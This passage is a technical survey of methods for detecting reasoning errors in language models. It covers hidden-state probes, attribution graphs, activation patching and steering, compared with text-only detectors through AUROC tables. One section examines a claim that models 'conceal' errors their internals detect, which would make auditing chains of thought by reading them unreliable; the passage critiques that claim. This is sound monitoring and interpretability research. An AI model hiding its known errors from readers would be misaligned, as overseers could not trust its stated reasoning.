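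Token probabilities can also help after an answer is known to be wrong. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) compared small models with their versions from before reasoning training. They measured how much of a failed chain the two versions disagreed on, whether the disagreement was concentrated at a few points, and how much probability the model left for other choices at the weakest point. They used these measures to sort failed problems into four groups. Trying again solved 65.1 per cent of the problems in one group but 39.6 per cent in another. The measures could not predict which remedy would work best for a particular problem, so they are better for allocating computation across many problems than for diagnosing one chain.

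### How to build a probe

A probe looks for a pattern in the hidden states that goes with errors. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions, say 1,000, and label each chain 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. To detect wrong steps, label the steps instead.
2. Run the model over each chain and save one hidden state, such as the one at layer 16 for the last token. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An alternative is to average the states over all the tokens in a step.
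3. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability that the chain is wrong: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label.
4. Repeat this for other layers and choose the layer that does best on a second set of questions.
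5. Measure the AUROC on a third set of questions, which played no part in the training or the choice of layer.

The third set is essential. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 1,000 chains perfectly, even if the labels are random. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem but does not remove it. Choosing among the 33 layers on the test questions would also inflate the score, because a layer can score well by chance. All chains for the same question have to go in the same set, because they have much in common besides their correctness.

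Even a careful split leaves other shortcuts. New questions from the same collection share its topics and wording, so a stricter test uses a different collection. A probe can also do well by detecting which questions are hard, and none of the five steps prevents this. Yuan and colleagues' probe follows the same general procedure.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can predict correctness from the hidden states, but not that the model itself uses that information.

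### Reading mistakes before and during a chain

In *Physics of Language Models*, an early demonstration, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created the iGSM problems described above and trained a version of GPT-2, an old design small enough to control completely, on those problems alone. The model solved 99 per cent of new problems of the same kind, usually without computing any quantity the answer did not need.

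Before the model wrote anything, probes could already read from its hidden states which quantities were necessary, which suggests how it managed this. Probing also explained some of its systematic mistakes, and sometimes predicted them before the first word of the solution. These mistakes did not come from random token sampling. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made similar mistakes, but the researchers had no access to their hidden states. They also declined to claim that the findings apply directly to large models, which learn from far more varied text. In the larger open models that Afzal and colleagues tested, forecasts from the prompt were right at most about three quarters of the time.

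Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, moved the probe to the middle of long chains. A reasoning model may propose an answer, write "wait" and then propose another. The researchers split chains from six open models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) at words like "wait". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the correct one. The probe read the last layer at the end of each part. It could be a small neural network, but a linear probe often did just as well.

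The table shows the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the collection used for training and on others. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, but even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67 there. The logic probe ranked mathematical answers quite well, but its probabilities for them were much less reliable. When a well-calibrated probe gives a set of answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them are. The logic probe's stated and actual rates differed by an average of 0.07 on logic questions and 0.31 on AIME. A user who wanted to act on a fixed threshold would have to recalibrate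 the probe for each kind of problem.

The signal also appeared before the intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a part, 69 per cent halfway and 79 per cent at its best. A part may already contain a written error at these points, so the figures do not show that the probe predicted mistakes before they were written. Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop reasoning once it rated an answer as very likely correct, which cut token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models hold information about correctness but do not use it efficiently.

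A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, did much worse than one on its reasoning counterpart. Training on long chains may strengthen the signal the probe uses, but the two models also wrote very different chains, which could explain the gap.

### Errors that a model repeats

Checking whether samples agree cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. The paper compares detectors on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, using short questions about science and general knowledge. The table gives the AUROC averaged over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

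| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy detected errors nearly as well as the probe when the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, where the model repeated the same wrong answer. The probe also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that they look more like correct answers even in the hidden states. In model families with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors that varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which checking for agreement between samples misses, therefore make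 up a growing share of the errors that remain.

Different models seldom make the same mistake. Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined that probe's score with the score of a probe on the first model. When Qwen2.5-72B read science answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe and had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.825 for the smaller model's probe alone.

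The second model receives only the question and the text of the answer, so it is a text-only detector by the usual definition. It is stronger than the model that wrote the answers, and it outperformed a probe inside that model. However, the answers were short statements of fact, and the larger model may have done better because it had learned more facts.

Reasoning appears to make wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If there are n wrong answers and n_a of them are a, this is

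C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The three wrong answers in the tank example, 40, 40 and 48, give C = 1/3. On MATH-500, turning on the reasoning mode raised the average C from 0.38 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.30 to 0.49 for Qwen3-32B. It rose in all ten comparisons across five question sets. The models were also right more often with reasoning on, so these comparisons covered different failures in each mode. But C still rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems that were difficult in both modes.

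This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems where the vote was in doubt. Giving more weight to confident attempts did not help. The study tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and weighting was never significantly better than a simple majority after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose a different answer from the majority in only 1.5 per cent of cases.

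### A graph of one step's computation

Zhao and colleagues went further than using a probe and tried to trace how a model computes a reasoning step. The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom have a clear meaning, so their method, CRV, first makes the model easier to interpret.

The researchers trained a substitute, called a transcoder, for the small network in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The transcoder gives nearly the same output for the same input, but computes it using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret a feature from the text that activates it. One might respond to multiplication.

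With the transcoders in place, a program builds a graph for each step of the chain. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and the weight of each link estimates how much one node contributed to the next. The program traces the strongest influences backwards from the output, then removes the weaker parts of the graph, keeping enough to account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output.

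The third stage turns the graph into a list of measurements, including how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely the nodes are connected and how uncertain the output is. Finally, a classifier made of many small decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the step is wrong.

The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and GSM8K. A program labelled the steps in the first two sets. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the steps in GSM8K, and people checked a large sample of its labels. The table gives the AUROC for single steps.

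| Detector | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Energy, from the outputs before conversion to probabilities | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

CRV performed best on all three sets, but its lead is weak evidence on whether detectors that use a model's internals outperform those that read its text. None of the competing detectors was a critic or a process reward model that reads the step. In the two synthetic sets, the labels came from a program that evaluated the written expressions, so a text-only program already finds every error there. The probes were also surprisingly weak. They judged single steps written by an ordinary model, few of which contained errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probes judged answers proposed by reasoning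 models.

False alarms would also limit CRV in practice. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 per cent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent of those in GSM8K. When the researchers plotted the measurements, the wrong steps fell within the range of the correct ones, but some correct steps fell in a region with no wrong ones. CRV may therefore be better at identifying some correct steps than at picking out the wrong ones.

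The patterns barely transferred between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 and one trained on logic scored 0.44. Both did worse than the energy score, at 0.63. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, with scores of 0.65 on logic, 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K. A single classifier can evidently learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

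The graph is useful mainly because it can suggest what went wrong. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The researchers found an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication, set it to zero and ran the step again. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

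These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but they are individual cases, which the researchers present as a proof of concept. They also think CRV requires too much computation for routine checking. Its more realistic use is to help a developer find out why a known error occurred.

### Movement between layers and links between steps

Other methods look at how hidden states change. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) starts from the displacement between neighbouring layers. For token t and layer ℓ,

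d_{t,ℓ} = h_{t,ℓ+1} − h_{t,ℓ}.

Displacement, the change in a model's hidden state from one layer to the next, leaves out whatever stays the same between layers. This removes some traces of wording and topic, which an ordinary probe might exploit, but also some useful information. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a probe on a single layer chose the right answer 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for displacement alone.

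The method therefore adds back some of the information that the subtraction removed. One component records which of 128 regions contains the state of the answer's last token. Another records the direction, but not the length, of the states at six middle layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained the combined detector on ARC-Challenge and tested it on seven other question sets. It chose the right answer 75.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.2 per cent for displacement alone and 64.1 per cent for the single-layer probe.

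This is good transfer, but the task differs from checking a reasoning chain. The researchers gave the model a question with several ready-made answers, ran it once per answer, and had the detector choose among them. The "reasoning errors" in the title are wrong answers, not faulty steps the model wrote. Such tests can also easily go wrong. The researchers excluded two factual question sets because always choosing the shortest answer, without any model, was right 88.8 and 95.9 per cent of the time.

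Jiang and colleagues follow the hidden state from token to token instead, which does apply to written chains. They project the last layer's states onto eight directions that distinguish right from wrong chains in labelled examples. With z_t for the result at token t, they define progress over a chain of T tokens as

M = ‖z_T − z_0‖ / T.

They also measure how sharply the path bends. Correct chains tended to move further per token and bend less. For R1-Llama-8B, the two measures together gave an AUROC of 0.83 on GPQA, compared with 0.76 for the linear probe. On MATH, both methods scored 0.75. The movement measure, M, divides the distance by the number of tokens, so a long chain tends to score low even if it ends just as far from where it started. Wrong chains are often longer, so part of the signal may be length, which a reader can measure without hidden states.

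Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, examined how much each step draws on earlier ones. Attention assigns a weight A to every earlier token k when the model predicts token t. The researchers multiplied this weight by the effect that a small change in it would have on the prediction loss, L_t, and averaged the size of the result over the layer's H attention units:

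I_{t←k} = (1/H) Σ |A_{t,k} · ∂L_t/∂A_{t,k}|.

Each token's scores were then rescaled to add up to one and averaged for each pair of steps. The resulting map shows, for example, how strongly step 12 depends on step 3.

Wrong chains differed from right ones in two ways. In the early layers, each step depended mostly on itself and its neighbours, and much less on the question. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster, so the final summary depended mainly on itself and the last few steps. Both patterns would fit a model losing track of a condition, as Qwen3-8B did in a logic puzzle when it contradicted an assumption it had made 24 steps earlier.

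The maps describe an average difference, and Xu, Pan and colleagues use them to design a remedy, not to score individual chains. Their program, StepFlow, keeps a minimum level of attention on earlier text in the model's early layers and carries a summary of each step into the next in its late layers. On AIME 2025, it raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model from 54.9 to 66.7 per cent. Among the failures it corrected on AIME problems, the researchers classed 38 per cent as forgotten premises, 34 per cent as errors in carrying a result forward, and only 10 to 14 per cent as conceptual errors. They regard the causal link between the maps and the improvement as suggestive, since an intervention can help even if the original diagnosis was wrong.

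### Correct answers from the hidden states of failed chains

A failed chain may also contain the information needed for a right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this with activation patching, which here meant copying hidden states between two runs on the same GSM8K question. In the first run, the model wrote a chain. In the second, the prompt told it to give only the answer, and without patching Llama 3.1 8B was right 8.7 per cent of the time. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the second prompt's last token with that of one token in the chain, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

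For 99.5 per cent of the questions, at least one patch led to the right answer. The model's chains had been wrong on about 200 questions, and every patch failed on only six of these. But a typical chain allows nearly 3,000 patches, one for each token at half of the layers, and the researchers counted a question as recovered if any of them worked, which makes some success likely. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still produced the right answer. The content of the states therefore matters, but disturbing the model can sometimes be enough to correct its answer.

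After the patch, the model was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote a full chain, but only 10.8 per cent when it gave a bare answer. Many patches therefore seem to have started a new attempt at the problem instead of revealing a solution that was already there. It would be useful to compare the patched runs with the same number of fresh chains, since some of those would also succeed.

A randomly chosen correct chain had a higher share of successful patches than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.82). Counting successful patches requires knowing the correct answer, so this is not a practical detector.

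In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the work to 25 tasks and trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed. On new questions from the same task, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes need correct answers only for training, but they predict whether a state will work when patched into another run, not whether the chain it came from is right.

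The researchers also averaged the successful states in each chain, c⁺, and the unsuccessful ones, c⁻, and computed a direction for the question:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

They turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt towards d before the model wrote anything. Average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen. When the models wrote full chains, Llama averaged 69 per cent and Qwen 77 per cent. Of the questions each model had got wrong with both prompts, Llama answered 64 per cent correctly after the change and Qwen 70 per cent.

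Researchers need the correct answer to construct each of these directions, because they use it to classify states as successful. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful states are those that make the model answer yes, so the direction may encode the answer the researchers supplied. This explanation is less convincing for arithmetic, where the model wrote out intermediate calculations after the change. But the benefit disappeared without the answer to the particular question. An average direction for each task left accuracy at 46 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen, and a first attempt to predict the direction from the prompt alone did no better than the unmodified prompt.

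## Text and hidden states compared on the same chains

Researchers can test how much hidden states help detect errors by comparing a probe that reads them with a text-only detector on the same chains. The probe often performs better, but its advantage depends heavily on how capable the text-only detector is.

### A probe and a word count

Yuan and colleagues claim that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in their answers. They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. For each model, they trained a probe on complete chains for 100 problems.

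They first scored the probes by cross-validation, testing each fifth of the training problems with a probe trained on the other four fifths. The AUROC ranged from 0.669 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B and exceeded 0.9 for five of the nine models. They also report scores of 0.724 to 0.956 for five models on 200 new problems. The smallest model's score fell from 0.918 to 0.724, perhaps because they had chosen the layer that scored best on the training problems.

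The table compares the probe for Qwen2.5-3B with detectors that need no labelled examples.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.823 |
| The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.721 |
| A probe trained without labels | 0.718 |
| Log-probability of the chain | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

To measure stated confidence, the researchers asked the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.87 for right chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. For 65 per cent of the wrong chains, the model rated its answer at least 4 even though the probe classified the chain as more likely wrong than right.

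Some of the probe scores may reflect cut-off or unrecognised answers rather than faulty reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33 per cent of the training problems, fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 35 per cent, although a model of its size should do much better on MATH. Many of its "wrong" chains may have hit the length limit or given the answer in a form that the program did not recognise. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.917 with only ten training problems, which also suggests that the correct and incorrect chains differed in some obvious way. A reader could see a missing answer in the text too, but the paper reports no text classifier for complete chains.

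Yuan and colleagues compare hidden states with text on only the first step of each chain. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.787, and the text classifier reached 0.590. The classifier used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that occur in few other texts. They call the difference of 0.197 the concealment gap and conclude that auditing chains by reading them is unreliable.

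### What the concealment gap can support

A word count does not capture how an argument proceeds, so its failure does not show that a better text-based method would also fail. It also used only the words of the first step, whereas the probe used a hidden state that depends on the question. Part of the gap may therefore come from information in the question about how difficult it is.

The numbers are also imprecise. The first-step score comes from 89 chains and has a 95 per cent interval of 0.634 to 0.840, but elsewhere the paper gives the sample for this comparison as 200. It reports no interval for the word-count classifier or for the difference. If about half of the 89 chains were wrong, the margin of error on the classifier's score of 0.590 would be roughly ±0.12, and the two intervals would overlap. The difference could still be real, but its size is very uncertain. In the smaller sample,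 the probe reached 0.800 on complete chains, far below the 0.953 in the table above.

The paper's example of a concealed error is easy to detect by reading. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks for the weekly total. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then writes "Weekly milk = 260 × 30 = 7800 liters", using 30 days instead of 7. It rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe puts the chance that the chain is wrong at 93 per cent. The paper states that no surface-level cue distinguishes this chain from a correct one. That may be true of hedges and word counts, but the wrong number of days is visible in the text.

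The timing of the signal does not establish concealment either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe scores of right and wrong chains differed most at the first step, by 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the chain. We would expect the growth in the 7B model if the probe responds to errors as the model writes them, though Yuan and colleagues argue that neither pattern fits a probe that only measures the quality of the text.

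The study shows that stated confidence is a poor guide to errors and that a probe extracts much more information from a first step than a word count does. It remains untested whether a capable critic, given the question and the same first step, would match the probe.

### Four attempts to repair the reasoning

If a model's hidden states indicate that its reasoning is going wrong, a developer might use them to correct the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to do this with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

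They began with steering. With ŵ for the probe's weights scaled to length 1, they changed each hidden state h to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ.

Setting α to 1 removes the part of the state that points in the probe's error direction, and a larger α reverses it. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 53 to at most 56 per cent, then fell to 47 per cent at the strongest setting. The larger model's accuracy rose from 60 to at most 64 per cent.

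They also had each model write up to 12 chains per problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. With 12 chains, this gave 62 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 70 per cent for the larger one, while a majority vote gave 75 per cent for both. At least one of the 12 chains was right for 88 and 91 per cent of the problems, so using the probe often meant choosing a wrong chain when a right one was available.

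Asking the models to review and correct their solutions lowered accuracy by three points. When the researchers asked for corrections only to answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

Finally, they used activation patching on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They copied hidden states from a right chain into a new attempt, either replacing the original states or blending the two:

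h′ = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct.

With an equal blend, accuracy fell from 65 to 0 per cent for the smaller model and from 33 to 7 per cent for the larger one. One variant, subtracting the error direction, raised the larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, but the paper's summary of the results omits this gain. The larger model's percentages in this test are all consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems.

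Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, but their experiments don't rule out a causal role. Choosing among finished chains and asking for a revision both failed, but neither changes the hidden states, so neither tests whether those states have a causal role. The equal blend produced incoherent text, which suggests that it damaged the model's processing in general. Other interventions have had more success. By adding a vector to a model's hidden states, Phan and colleagues changed how often it overcame planted errors, and Mehrafarin and colleagues obtained right answers by copying a single state from one run to another.

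The probe did not choose well among finished chains, which also casts doubt on it as a detector. If it could rank right and wrong attempts at the same problem with an AUROC near 0.95, it should have picked a right chain for most problems that had one. Much of its test-set score may therefore come from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones.

### A trained classifier that reads the question

Afzal and colleagues gave their text-based detector a better chance. Their probe was a small neural network that took one hidden state as input, and the text-based detector was BERT, an older language model, with a similar classifier. Both detectors' input included the question. They trained both on 10,000 chains and tested them on 1,000 new ones, half of which were correct.

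The table shows the percentage of chains that each detector classified correctly, first with only the question and then with the complete chain. The sets contain algebra problems (AQuA), olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises.

| Writing model and problems | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | BERT, full chain | Probe, full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 69.4 |
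| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school | 66.2 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, school | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 71.4 |

The probe beat the text reader in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 18.8 points. This is better evidence for hidden states than the first-step result above, because the text reader had the question and plenty of training data. The probe's lead before the chain begins may be slightly overstated, since the researchers appear to have picked the layer that gave the best accuracy on the test set.

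BERT is still poor at interpreting mathematics. On the school exercises, its accuracy fell from 66.2 to 62.4 per cent as it received more of each Llama chain. The longer input still contained the question, so a more capable model should have done at least as well. The decline therefore reflects BERT's inability to use the additional text rather than a lack of evidence in it. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens. Llama's olympiad chains averaged about 400 in Llama's tokens, excluding the question, so BERT probably never received the end of many of them.

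BERT did better when failures had a recognisable wording. Mistral's wrong AQuA chains often included a claim that the multiple-choice options contained a mistake. On this set, BERT beat the probe at five of the nine intermediate points where the researchers tested both. Its accuracy rose from 60.1 per cent with the question alone to 71.8 per cent with the full chain.

The labels add some uncertainty. GPT-4o mini labelled all the training chains and Mistral's test chains, while people labelled Llama's test chains. Where both labelled the same chains, they agreed on 90.9 to 94.8 per cent of them. If a probe and a text classifier differ by only two or three points, different labels could easily reverse which one scores higher.

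### Errors that show in the form of an answer

Villuri and colleagues present the main challenge to claims of hidden knowledge. In one experiment, models read the premises of a logic problem and wrote the conclusion themselves. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the conclusion was correct and compared them with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

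With correctness labels based on matching keywords, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new problem structures and the probe 0.856. Two leading language models then judged the answers more carefully. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness. Under a lenient definition, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the visible features with the probe gave no improvement.

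The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a reader could recognise a bad answer by its form. This makes the task unusually easy to solve from surface features, and the result would not carry over to a fluent chain with a misread premise. But it shows that a probe can reach an AUROC above 0.8 on a task where the hidden states add nothing to what is visible in the text.

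The keyword labels counted 15.7 per cent of answers as correct, while the stricter judges accepted only 5.5 per cent. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its wording, and hidden states carry information about wording. A probe can therefore learn to predict the labels without detecting whether the logic is correct.

### A model that always answered yes

Villuri and colleagues' other main experiment removes these visible differences by asking only for a YES or NO on whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises. The 1,200 questions used 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Half the candidates were valid, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning.

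Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent and its answers gave a reader no information. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The hidden states seem to encode whether a conclusion is valid, even though the model's answers don't reflect it.

Before a model writes a word, it computes a score for every token, and a higher score means a higher probability. The output margin is the difference between two of these scores:

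m = score(YES) − score(NO).

If the model has to choose between the two words, it outputs YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.3, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 1.9. The model outputs YES for all four and is right about two. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a threshold of 3 instead of 0 would classify all four correctly.

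Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern. Its margin was positive for every question, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but was usually larger for valid conclusions. The margin alone reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The threshold averaged 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

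The correction needs no labels if the user knows that half the conclusions are valid. Placing the threshold at the median margin gave the same 81 per cent accuracy. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and raising accuracy to 81.9 per cent while largely preserving the order of the margins. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a related recovery on controlled logic questions, where shifting the decision threshold helped even when it was fitted on only 25 unlabelled examples.

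The gap between margin and probe narrowed in larger models. The leads in the last row come from unrounded scores.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Lead of the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

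The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on written answers because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin between the YES and NO token scores avoided that problem. A user could therefore recover most of the apparently hidden knowledge from token scores, without access to the hidden states.

A small difference remained. At 8 billion parameters, the 95 per cent interval for the probe's lead ran from just above zero to 0.019. A probe gave the right verdict in 63.4 per cent of the 82 cases where the 4-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly. So hidden states still helped with some of the errors, although a lead of 0.008 would make little difference to most users.

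On the same questions, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states classified 89.8 per cent of the conclusions correctly. Qwen3-4B, reading the same premises and conclusions as text, got 93.2 per cent right, and Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, got 92.1 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B reached 90.2 per cent when it could write out its reasoning first. A moderately stronger model reading only the text, or the same model using more computation, therefore did at least as well as the probe.

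### Where the threshold account stops

Changing the threshold can correct a model's answers only if its margins are in roughly the right order. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the margins of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, apparently because it mixed up what the letters stood for.

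They also found that the probe had a clearer lead on a task in which an ant moves up, down, left and right on a grid and the model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone gave no clue. On routes of two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin scored 0.587 and the probe scored 0.704. On routes of four to six moves, the scores were 0.538 and 0.581, so neither method worked well. The model probably could not follow the longer routes without writing out the steps, and a probe cannot recover a result that the model never computed. A program could judge every position correctly by adding up the moves.

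These experiments cover single judgements about conclusions that the researchers supplied, not chains that the models wrote. A long chain can go wrong at many points, and no single pair of words has scores that would reveal the error. The result is a reason to compare every probe with the model's output scores, but it does not show that those scores would match a probe on ordinary reasoning.

### What hidden states add to the output

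A probe can perform well alone and still add little to a detector that already uses the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this addition directly. They built a combined detector S from the prompt, the text of the answer, its form, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated attempts. They then added the prediction of a probe H and calculated

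gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S).

Two models answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In the recall task, a model had to name the catalogue identifier of a weakness or attack method, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Output only | Probe only | Output and probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
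| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

By itself, the probe performed best on the recall task, but it added almost nothing there. The identifiers alone were enough to detect most of the errors, with an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so the hidden states could improve detection only slightly. On multiple choice, the probe performed worse by itself but improved detection more.

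The gain also depended on how much of the answer the output detector received. In the multiple-choice task, it initially received only the option the model had chosen. Qwen usually wrote just a letter, but Llama often added an explanation. When Li and colleagues included Llama's full response, the output detector improved to 0.769 and the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent gain was information already in the explanation.

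The text part of this detector was again a word count, which uses no knowledge of cybersecurity and so could not separate true explanations from false ones. The remaining 0.039 may therefore overstate what a more knowledgeable reader would miss by having only the text. The answers were also much shorter than a typical chain. But the method would suit chains well, because it measures how much hidden states add to everything already available to the user.

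### Tasks on which prompted readers fail

Capable text readers do not always outperform other methods. In 2026 Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing methods that analyse chains. They compared GPT-5.2 with several kinds of probe and a TF-IDF classifier. GPT-5.2 read the chains with a description of the task, and sometimes with a few labelled examples. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a paper on the same tasks, reports that leading language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance, and that no method was best on every task.

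One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from each point and kept only points where at least 45 continuations agreed. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 when trained on other kinds of problems, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance.

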